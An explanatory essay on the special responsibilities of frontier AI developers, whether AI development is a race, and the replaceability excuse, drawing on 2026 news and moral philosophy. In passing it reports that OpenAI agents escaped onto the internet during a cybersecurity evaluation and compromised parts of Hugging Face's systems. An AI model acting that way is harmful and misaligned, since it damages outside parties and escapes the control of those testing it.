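# The responsibility of leading AI developers, and whether AI development is a race to be won

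## Who builds frontier AI, and what do "responsibility" and "race" mean here?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. There are few of them, because training such a model takes more computing power than most businesses or universities could afford. They compete for the same chips, researchers, customers and investors. Some of their leaders think the technology could go catastrophically wrong, but often add that they cannot slow down much alone because a less careful competitor would move ahead. If that is so, it matters a good deal what these companies owe to everyone else, and whether they really are in a race that one of them could win.

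### The developers and the money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell little besides their models. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so both can fund AI with advertising revenue. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of Grok, merged with SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has many more contenders. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Zhipu (or Z.ai) came out of Tsinghua University, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, ByteDance and dozens of others train their own models.

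How many of these count as frontier developers depends on how close to the top they must be. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) gave scores on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Some of the gap comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method. American limits on renting computing power abroad may add to it. Zhipu's next flagship was already behind schedule in November, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

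Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares jumped in early trading, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion for part of the day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI, still private, raised money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited by Nairametrics (*OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

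The size of Anthropic's spending commitments bears most directly on pace. Financial Express reported in *Anthropic IPO* that by the end of September the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 27 times what it took in over nine months, and it will have to pay these bills whether or not its next model is ready. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models.

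### What kind of race?

Worry about an AI race predates ChatGPT. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, researchers agreed on 23 principles for AI. One, on avoiding a race, was that developers should work together so that nobody would skimp on safety, as Conn (2017) recounted in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot within three months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Asilomar meeting, published an open letter calling on every laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought at the time that slowing down made little sense because models were still too weak to act coherently on their own, as Business Standard recounted.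 In September 2026 he and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Racing, in the sense that worries people, means choosing to move faster than one would otherwise think safe in order to beat a rival. People use the word for at least four situations, which differ in what the runner-up gets.

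In ordinary market competition, the runner-up can stay in business. Companies sell similar products and customers can switch between them, so a firm that ships three months late loses some sales but may win them back with a better product. There is no finish line, and "winning" can mean several things. One company may top a benchmark while another has more revenue and a third has its assistant inside the software that offices already use. *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, published by International Business Times in October 2026, pointed out that none of those four laboratories had defined winning. Market competition can still be brutal. Conn quoted Musk as saying, "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you."

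In a patent race, the first laboratory to invent something gets the exclusive right to it, and a laboratory that finishes a week later gets nothing for its investment. AI development is comparable only if it has a definite finish line and the winner can shut the others out afterwards. Under those assumptions, a small gain in speed can be worth almost the whole prize, so each contestant has a strong reason to take a little less care in order to move faster.

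In AI, the usual candidate for the role of the patent is recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI models to build more capable ones. If each generation speeds up the making of the next, the developer that gets there first might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. The full version, in which a model builds its successor without people, does not exist yet. OpenAI says so too, though its agents already complete some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, according to Business Standard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and telling investors that the company will lose to rivals without it. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that its use of AI in research may advance capabilities faster than safety work can follow,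 as CNA reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*.

An arms race doesn't need a prize. Each side builds weapons because the other does, and any strength one side gains makes the other less secure. Both can end up poorer and no safer than if neither had started, but neither dares to stop first because it cannot trust the other to hold back or check that it has. The comparison fits companies only loosely. A better model at OpenAI threatens Anthropic's sales, but it endangers Anthropic's staff no more than anyone else. When AI companies cut corners, most of the danger falls on people who are not competing. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn also quoted, had this in mind when he called cutting corners on safety "just an act of selfishness," because it raises the risk of harm to everybody for a better chance at private gain.

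In a contest between states, the competitors are countries rather than companies. Such a contest need not be an arms race; the United States and the Soviet Union competed to put a man on the moon largely for prestige. Someone who describes AI this way, as the American government does when it talks of winning, assumes that a company's lead belongs in some useful sense to its country, and that being ahead matters more than how well either country does. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Treating the contest as one between two countries is also a simplification, since Gul describes Chinese developers as competing with one another as fiercely as with anyone overseas.

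### What safety effort consists of

A company that races gives up safety effort, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer spends on making a model safe, including time spent waiting. This matters only if such effort changes the outcome, and Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it does. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, although people tend to imagine that chance as fixed. He has an obvious interest in this view, since it allows a careful company to go on building, but it is hard to deny in the concrete cases.

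Before a model is released, the developer's staff and outside assessors try to get it to do things it should not, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This testing ties up skilled people and expensive machines, and the model earns nothing until it goes on sale. The tests also carry risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard explained that the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the evaluation was meant to find the most they could do.

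A common safeguard against misuse is the classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers for signs of harm, such as an attempted cyberattack. It uses computing power on every exchange and will block some customers with honest purposes. A weak classifier can also delay sales. Anthropic has kept some newer models from general release until its classifiers improve, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the newsletter Tech Trenches.

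Developers also have to protect the model itself. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without any of the safeguards around it. To guard the weights, a company has to restrict who can reach them, which slows down its own researchers, and find the holes in its systems before someone else does. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, as Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company supplied that number, which gives outsiders little idea of how serious the problems were.

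Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Staff time is the main resource this work uses. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic will therefore get the contributions those employees would have made to its next model later or not at all.

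Waiting may be the most burdensome measure for a company whose lead over the next competitor is a matter of months, even though it requires no action. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, and has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so nobody can check the delay. This seems right about the length of the delay, but there is evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. It had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus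 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He also uses "race" in two further senses, neither of which has an endpoint. In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or might. In a race to the top, competitors copy one another's better safety practices to win staff, customers or public trust.

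### Kinds of responsibility

Someone who asks who was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face may want to know who should answer for it, repair the damage and take the blame. This is responsibility for past harm. It requires conduct that led to the harm and usually a fault, such as ignoring a danger that a careful person would have noticed. The question may also be about who is responsible for preventing another break-in. Responsibility for what happens next can fall on people who have done nothing wrong, because they are in a position to prevent the harm or have promised to. For example, a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before anyone is in trouble.

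Either kind of responsibility can be legal or moral. Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator can enforce. Moral responsibility covers what other people can fairly demand of a company, or blame it for, whether or not any law backs them up. It often goes further than legal responsibility, so a developer could comply with every law and still behave recklessly, particularly with a technology that legislators have barely begun to regulate.

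Anthropic's situation shows how these kinds of responsibility differ. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The coalition is trying to hold the companies legally responsible for something they have already done, although the catastrophe has not happened. Anthropic also has a legal duty that looks forward. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it told investors that, as a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty leaves open how much weight each of the three should get. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary"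 to be confident that the company's systems are safe, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. People can hold him morally to that promise, but it is much less clear how a court could enforce it.

The law also has difficulty with very large harms. According to the International Business Times article *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against. If such an incident happened and the company's own assets also fell short, most of the victims would go unpaid even if a court found Anthropic liable for all the damages.

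## Why would leading AI developers owe more than other companies?

Companies share many duties, such as obeying the law and not defrauding their customers. A special responsibility is a further duty that an agent has because of what it does, knows, controls or has promised. There are at least six reasons to think that frontier AI developers have one. Each combines a general moral premise with a fact about the companies, and each supports a somewhat different duty, so a company that can rebut one reason may be unable to rebut another.

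### Imposing risk without consent

Anyone who exposes other people to serious danger without their consent owes them more care than someone who doesn't. By their own account, frontier developers expose almost everyone to such a danger. OpenAI has called the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) potentially catastrophic, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Frontier developers therefore owe special care to everyone they put at risk, including people who have never used a chatbot.

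*Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, gives this argument its most general support. Goodin opposes the common view that strangers deserve only what is left after we have looked after family, friends and people we have made promises to. He thinks all these duties have one source. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post about the book, quotes his rule that agents have special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are especially vulnerable to, or dependent on, the agents' choices. Someone in Lagos may be vulnerable in this sense to a San Francisco developer's decision about whether a model is ready.

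A model that helped someone start a pandemic could kill people on every continent, most of whom have no vote in the country where its developer works. Critics can point out that motorists, airlines and power stations also put people at risk without each person's consent. If that were wrong in itself, almost every useful activity would have to stop. But most people endangered by traffic also benefit from roads, and they can vote for lower speed limits.

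In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argues that people may sometimes gamble with their own interests and even with other people's, but never with the existence of humanity. When that is at stake, he thinks they should act on the bad forecast rather than the good one. Taken literally, this is too strict, because refusing to develop a technology can also carry a small chance of disaster, for instance if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic. It is enough for the argument that a developer must do more to show its precautions are adequate when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse.

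In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) tells people not to "compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He meant this for public policy and not for private conduct, because he thought private conduct does not have effects on that scale. That reason does not apply to a company whose models could cause a global catastrophe.

### Knowing what outsiders cannot

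People who have information that others need to protect themselves, and cannot get elsewhere, should share it. Before anyone outside the company uses a model, its developer knows how it behaved in training and testing and what it can do. Developers should therefore investigate their models thoroughly and share the results with those who can act on them.

Patients depend on doctors in a similar way, since they can rarely judge a treatment for themselves. *Professional Responsibilities*, another blog post on Goodin, traces the strong duties of doctors, lawyers and teachers to this sort of dependence.

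But developers often don't understand their models very well either, and it seems odd to base a duty on knowledge they lack. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he was concerned that "no one is prepared" for what a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring, MyJoyOnline reported. Jonas has a good reply to this objection. He held that our knowledge must be in proportion to the scale of what we do but never quite will be, because our power to act grows faster than our power to predict. He concluded that admitting ignorance is part of the duty to know, and that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint. So a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous should say so and act more cautiously.

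Developers also decide how much others can find out. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly as much access as employees. Company policy therefore explains some of the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. Publishing everything would sometimes be reckless, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could serve as instructions. In those cases, developers have a duty to inform a regulator or evaluator who can keep the details confidential.

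### Being able to hold a model back

The duty to prevent a serious harm falls mainly on whoever is in a much better position than anyone else to prevent it and can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Before a model's release, its developer is usually the only one that can keep it from the public. The developer therefore has the duty to hold back a dangerous model, even if many other people have a stake in that decision.

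Jonas based responsibility on power more directly than most philosophers do. According to the sociologist Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), Jonas held that the extent and kind of people's power determine what they are responsible for, and that merely being capable of responsibility is enough to make them responsible. Jonas's model was a parent with a newborn child, who can offer nothing in return. Future generations are in the same position, since they cannot bargain with anyone alive now. Chernilo finds Jonas's direct appeal to nature as the source of moral norms rather naive, even troubling. One can agree with Chernilo and still keep the argument from power, because it rests just as well on ordinary cases such as a lifeguard's duty to the swimmers on her beach.

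A more serious objection is that ability alone seems a poor reason for a duty. If it were enough, the richest person in a city would have to solve all the city's problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* records a similar objection to the idea that countries should pay for climate policy according to their ability to pay. But a frontier developer's duty doesn't rest on ability alone, because the developer made the model it is able to withhold. It is more like the owner of a dangerous dog, who has to keep it on a lead, than like a rich bystander.

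A government could order a company to stop, but it would first have to know about the danger, and it would often have to learn of it from the company. Critics also argue that holding a model back is pointless if a competitor will soon release one just like it, which is the replaceability argument.

### Profiting

Those who gain from putting others at risk should pay a fair share of the cost of preventing and repairing the harm. The owners and many employees of frontier developers gain a great deal, so they should pay for safety work, and for compensation if harm occurs, before they ask the public to.

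The same reasoning appears in climate debates as the beneficiary-pays principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection, that people often have little control over whether they benefit. Someone born in an industrial country, for example, did not choose to gain from its past emissions. This objection hardly applies to AI founders and investors, who chose to enter the business. An objection to the related principle that polluters should pay is that few people knew before 1990 that greenhouse gases could change the climate. AI developers cannot claim similar ignorance. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic.

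The better objection is that if profiting from AI creates the duty, many others share it. Chip makers, cloud companies, pension funds and customers all gain from AI, and the public may one day gain more than any shareholder if AI helps to cure major diseases. A developer with large revenue may also not be making a profit, and Anthropic's spending commitments are many times its revenue. A defender of the argument can accept most of this, because chip makers and investors probably should contribute. But profit only helps to settle who should pay. It does little to settle who should test a model or decide on its release, so it would be a weak basis for special responsibility on its own.

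### Having promised

People who invite others to rely on a promise must keep it, or at least not drop it without good reason and fair warning. Frontier developers have made many promises in charters, safety policies and public statements, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives it a stated purpose beyond profit. These companies therefore owe what they promised, whether or not their competitors promised anything.

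Many of the commitments are vague. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is weaker than a promise, and OpenAI also reserves the right to change its principles, though it commits to being open about when, how and why. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

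Even a vague promise can create an obligation to people who act on it. Amodei says many employees joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. If Anthropic later dropped that practice without explanation, those employees could fairly complain that it had misled them. A company may revise a policy when it learns something new, but its promises have little value if it drops them once they become expensive to keep.

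Basing a developer's responsibility on its promises may reward silence, because a developer that makes no promises has none to break. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* contrasts Goodin's vulnerability-based theory with the view that special responsibilities come only from commitments people choose to make. If Goodin is right, a developer that makes no promises still has duties to the people it endangers, and making a promise adds to those duties.

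### Working ahead of the rules

AI models are changing faster than legislators can write rules for them. Where the law does not yet cover a danger, obeying the law is poor evidence that a developer has taken enough care. Developers should therefore hold themselves to a stricter standard than the law sets and help governments catch up.

In November 2026 Amodei was still offering only an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation. Governments can also withdraw their rules. A 2023 American executive order required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government, but a new administration revoked it early in 2025, according to the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI model drafted and Andrew Maynard edited.

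The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, support holding companies to a higher standard than the law requires. Under them, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not the local government meets its own duties. Companies should look for the harms their business might cause, act on what they find, and report on it. The principles are a widely accepted statement of what people may expect of a business, although they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly.

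Legislators who decline to require a safeguard have not forbidden companies to adopt it. They may have left it out deliberately because they thought it did more harm than good, and a company that adopts it anyway is then putting its own judgment above theirs. That would be a good objection if the company were breaking the law or forcing others to follow its policy. A company that lobbied against a rule can also hardly defend itself by citing the absence of that rule.

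Goodin's later work suggests that this duty is temporary. *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) treats special responsibilities as a way of dividing up duties that everyone has. States normally protect their own citizens because that arrangement works well, but refugees have no state to protect them, so other states must help. Similarly, if governments are the usual protectors against dangerous technology and have not yet done the job, some of that job falls to the companies for now. As governments take it on, the companies should give up their discretion and comply with government rules.

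### Is competition an excuse?

Developers often answer all six arguments by saying that competition leaves them little choice. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) examines the same plea from the owners and managers of clothing factories. They say they cannot afford better ventilation or shorter hours, because other factories would undercut them and the big retailers would take their orders elsewhere. She thinks there is often some truth in this.

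Young distinguishes two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, we blame the person whose voluntary act caused a harm. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, even if no one can trace a particular injury to a particular act. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Competition can therefore reduce a factory owner's blame for current conditions while leaving him with a duty to help change them.

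AI companies have less of an excuse than Young's factory owners, who ran small firms on the edge of bankruptcy and had almost no influence over their industry. A frontier developer can talk to its main competitors, advise governments and change what customers expect. The philosopher Maeve McKeown has refined Young's theory to account for such differences. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which applies both philosophers' ideas to how AI companies evaluate models, McKeown holds that powerful agents who can change an unjust structure have a moral responsibility to do so.

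Young's point about competition holds even if a risk of catastrophe is not an injustice in her sense. Several firms can sustain a dangerous system that none of them wanted, and each can still owe something towards changing it. Young was writing about systems that expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others power or wealth. AI development fits that description only in part, since its worst accidents could kill shareholders along with everyone else.

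### What does being in the lead add?

In a longer version of *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) gave four considerations for deciding how much each participant should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. An agent should do more if it has more influence over the system, benefits more from it, has a stake in changing it, or belongs to a group that can already act together. Frontier developers score highly on all four, but only some of this depends on being ahead of other developers.

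| Ground | Does a technical lead add to it? |
|---|---|
| Imposed risk | Partly. The leader creates dangers nobody has met before, but a follower with weak safeguards may be more dangerous. |
| Private knowledge | Yes. The leader learns what the next generation of models can do before anyone else. |
| Control | Yes. Only the leader can delay the arrival of a new capability by waiting. |
| Profit | No. It depends on earnings, and the technical leader may earn less than a rival. |
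| Promises | No. They bind whoever made them. |
| Lagging rules | Yes. Legislators have had the least time to consider the newest capabilities. |

Leading AI developers owe more mainly because they have more control over when a new capability becomes available. If one company is four months ahead of the second and six months ahead of the third, it can hold its model back for four months and, as long as nobody else speeds up, give the world four more months to prepare for its capabilities. If the third company holds back a similar model six months later, it avoids adding another source of risk, but customers can already buy the capability elsewhere. The leader can also wait those four months without losing first place, while the third company would fall further behind.

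Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards better practices, but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. A developer that seeks the lead to set a good example has to count the extra speed as a downside of its strategy.

### Don't managers owe their shareholders profit?

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic argument against special responsibilities for business in a 1970 essay in The New York Times Magazine. A corporate executive, he argued, is an employee of the owners and should generally make as much money for them as possible while obeying the law and respecting ethical custom. If he spends company money on a wider social good, he is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or employees. In effect he taxes them and decides how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected him to do either. On this view, if society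 wants safer AI, its elected government should pass a law.

Even Friedman required companies to compete without deception or fraud, so a developer could not hide dangerous test results or make safety promises it didn't intend to keep. His complaint about spending other people's money is also weaker when the owners agreed to it. People who bought Anthropic's shares could read in its prospectus that it must weigh other interests against theirs and that safety measures might slow it down.

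The larger problem is that Friedman's division of labour works only if the government does its part. In principle, the law makes polluters pay for the damage they do, so they pollute less to protect their profits. That stops working when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Shareholders keep the gains if a risky release goes well, but they can lose no more than their investment if it kills a million people. A manager maximising their expected profit would therefore take more risk than if the company had to bear the whole loss. Friedman was right that executives should not spend investors' money on whatever cause they like, but that objection does not apply to reducing a danger the company itself creates.

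### Isn't misuse the user's fault?

Defenders of AI companies can argue that a developer is no more to blame for a cyberattack planned with its model than a knife maker is for a robbery committed with its kitchen knife. The user chose the crime, while the developer sold a general tool to millions of honest people. If developers were held responsible for every bad use, they would have to watch their customers closely and refuse many harmless requests.

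This argument works for ordinary misuse. If someone asks a chatbot to polish a dishonest job application, it would be silly to hold the developer responsible for the lie. But one person's guilt does not remove another's responsibility. Young argues that the crimes of hired thugs who beat factory workers do not excuse the companies that rely on such factories. Similarly, if a developer knows that its model could help with a biological weapon and could block most such requests at a modest cost, it is responsible for leaving out the safeguard, even though the user would be guilty of the attack. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a business should try to prevent harms directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them.

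The objection also assumes that a user misuses the model. But when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI was testing them itself. Nobody outside the company had given the agents a criminal task, so there was no customer to blame.

### Who elected them?

Even people who dislike free markets can accept a version of Friedman's complaint about unelected executives. If frontier developers have all these special responsibilities, they would have to judge which risks are acceptable, who may use a dangerous model and how quickly a new capability should reach the world. These are political decisions that affect everyone, and nobody gave the companies authority to make them. A conscientious executive might make them well, but she would still be governing people who cannot remove her.

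OpenAI's leaders have said something similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in an older post that the limits and goals of very powerful AI should be set democratically. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposed concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals, but neither statement gives the public a way to overrule OpenAI.

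If the leading AI companies are to have less power, it matters how they lose it. If a court split the leading developer into three, there would be more competitors, and each might be in a greater hurry. If the leader published its model's weights, power would spread widely, but nobody could recall a dangerous copy. A company that doubts its authority to decide for others must still choose whether to release a finished model, and either choice affects everyone.

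For decisions of that kind, accountability is the better demand. A developer is accountable if somebody outside it can require its reasons, check its evidence and change the result. Evaluators whom a company chooses and may dismiss are a useful start, but the company still makes the final decision. A regulator or court that can overrule the company would make it much more accountable, although these institutions also make mistakes. The case for less power becomes strong where no such check is possible. If a company were about to build something that no outsider could understand in time or shut down afterwards, the company could not be held accountable and should not build it yet. Jonas reached a related conclusion when he wrote that morality must govern what people make "in the form of public policy".

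### What would the duty require, and of whom?

Developers would have to test their models before release and before heavy internal use, because a model can escape or do damage inside the company. They would have to disclose the results, including any that embarrass the company, to people who can judge them. They would have to hold a model back if the tests revealed a serious danger that the safeguards did not cover, or if the tests were too weak to show whether such a danger existed.

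Leading developers would also have to support rules that bind themselves. In Young's example, a legal minimum for working conditions protects decent employers from competitors who would otherwise undersell them. Amodei has proposed laws that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to keep AI from building its successors without people, and would slow frontier development as a whole. Such proposals deserve some suspicion, since a large company can often afford to follow rules that would ruin a small one. A company's support is more credible if the rule would burden it now and the company follows it before it becomes law.

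OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes responsibility for safety as a collective effort, and Pachocki has said that AI laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. Both claims are reasonable, but "collective" can easily come to mean that no one in particular has to act. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Many people contribute to a computer system, and when it hurts someone, each can point to another person's part in it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after a series of failures in its design, testing and use. A frontier model has far more contributors than the Therac-25 had. Nissenbaum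 thought that institutions should work harder to make people answerable when responsibility is spread among many contributors.

The company as a whole should provide what no individual can, such as the budget and computing power for testing, a written rule about who may stop a release, and protection for employees who report problems. Executives should answer for the decisions they control, including deadlines and bonuses. If they reward a team only for shipping on time, they cannot reasonably blame an engineer for cutting a test short. They also owe the board, regulators and the public an honest account of what the company knows.

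Individual researchers have less power, but they often see a problem first. They should report their results accurately, refuse to hide or soften a dangerous finding, and decline work that they believe would put others in serious danger. If managers ignore a serious warning, a researcher may have to take it to the board or a regulator. Few people could blame a junior engineer with a family and an insecure visa for doing less than a famous scientist who could easily find another job.

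*Structural Responsibility* argues that people inside an unjust structure can transform it, and criticises theorists who think they can only reproduce it. Some researchers conclude that they can only resign, but this argument gives them a reason to consider other options first. AI researchers are in a good position to try. They are scarce, and if Amodei is right that companies become interested in a safety practice after a few recruits mention it, a few dozen researchers who ask for the same practice together could have considerable influence over their employer.

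## If someone else will build it anyway, may a careful company build it?

Companies use two similar-sounding excuses for building a dangerous technology. The replaceability argument is that building it does no harm if someone else would have built it anyway. The other, which we can call the safer-hands argument, is that a careful company reduces the danger by building it, because whoever took its place would be more reckless. A company can't rely on both, because the first is sound only if the company's decision changes nothing important, and the second only if it changes a good deal. Even so, it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing.

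### Does it really make no difference?

In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that this would excuse almost anything. Someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, and few of us would accept the excuse from them.

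If we judge acts by their consequences, the excuse is surprisingly hard to fault. Glover starts with harms that many people cause together. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they return, and lunch is a hundred plates of a hundred beans each. The bandits now have moral doubts, so each takes only one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that we should hold each bandit responsible for his fraction of the total harm, which is one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

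The principle covers harms that build up by degrees, but not cases with what Glover calls an absolute threshold, such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. AI development includes both kinds of case. A company that hires scarce researchers, buys chips and shows investors they can make money slightly speeds up the whole field, and these small contributions add up like the beans. But once one developer has released a dangerous capability to the public, a second developer that releases the same capability may add very little to the harm.

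In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong, even though neither made any difference, given what the other did. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. So if two developers each release a model that helps amateurs make a pandemic virus, neither can defend itself by saying that the other did the same.

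Parfit defines the guilty group as the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill the man at once, without pain. Y does it only because the man is already dying. Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him, so Parfit holds X alone responsible and thinks Y acted rightly. If Y would have killed the man even without the poison, both X and Y would belong to the guilty group.

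A company that says its rivals force it to build is claiming to be the innocent Y. That is true only if it would stop if they stopped. If it would carry on without any rivals, because it wants the profits or the benefits of AI, it belongs to the group. The comparison also favors the company because in Parfit's story I have already drunk the poison, while the rivals' most dangerous models do not exist yet, and a new competitor may affect when they will.

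Replaceability also reduces the credit a company can take for doing good. In another of Parfit's examples, it takes four people to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and four others are ready to do it. I would add nothing by joining them, so I should save ten people somewhere else instead. By the same reasoning, if a company's model helps to cure a disease and a competitor's model would have done the same six months later, the company can take credit only for bringing the cure six months sooner. A company that discounts its harms because someone else would have caused them has to discount its benefits in the same way.

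A company also can't dismiss its contribution because it adds only a tiny chance of disaster. Parfit grants that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not for a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million people. A reactor also has many components that could fail on any day, so its engineers take the tiny risk many times. AI developers are in a similar position, since the possible harm is enormous and they take a new risk with every model. Aylsworth and Pham argue in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence* that pointing to the chance of crossing a threshold has limits as a general answer to collective harm. Even if they are right, Parfit's argument about sets of acts does not depend on such chances.

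For a leading developer, the replaceability argument fails mainly because it gets the facts wrong. Someone else would have built the new capability later, but the developer's lead determines how early it arrives.

Glover also considers the other effects of taking the job. A respected scientist who joins the weapons laboratory makes the field look more respectable to his colleagues. If he refuses on principle, he does a little for the moral climate of science, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. The other applicants, if turned down, would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. Some of these effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale makes the next more likely. A well-regarded company that enters frontier AI may start a spiral by persuading researchers and investors that serious people work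 there. Glover admits that such effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, but frontier developers are well known.

### George the chemist

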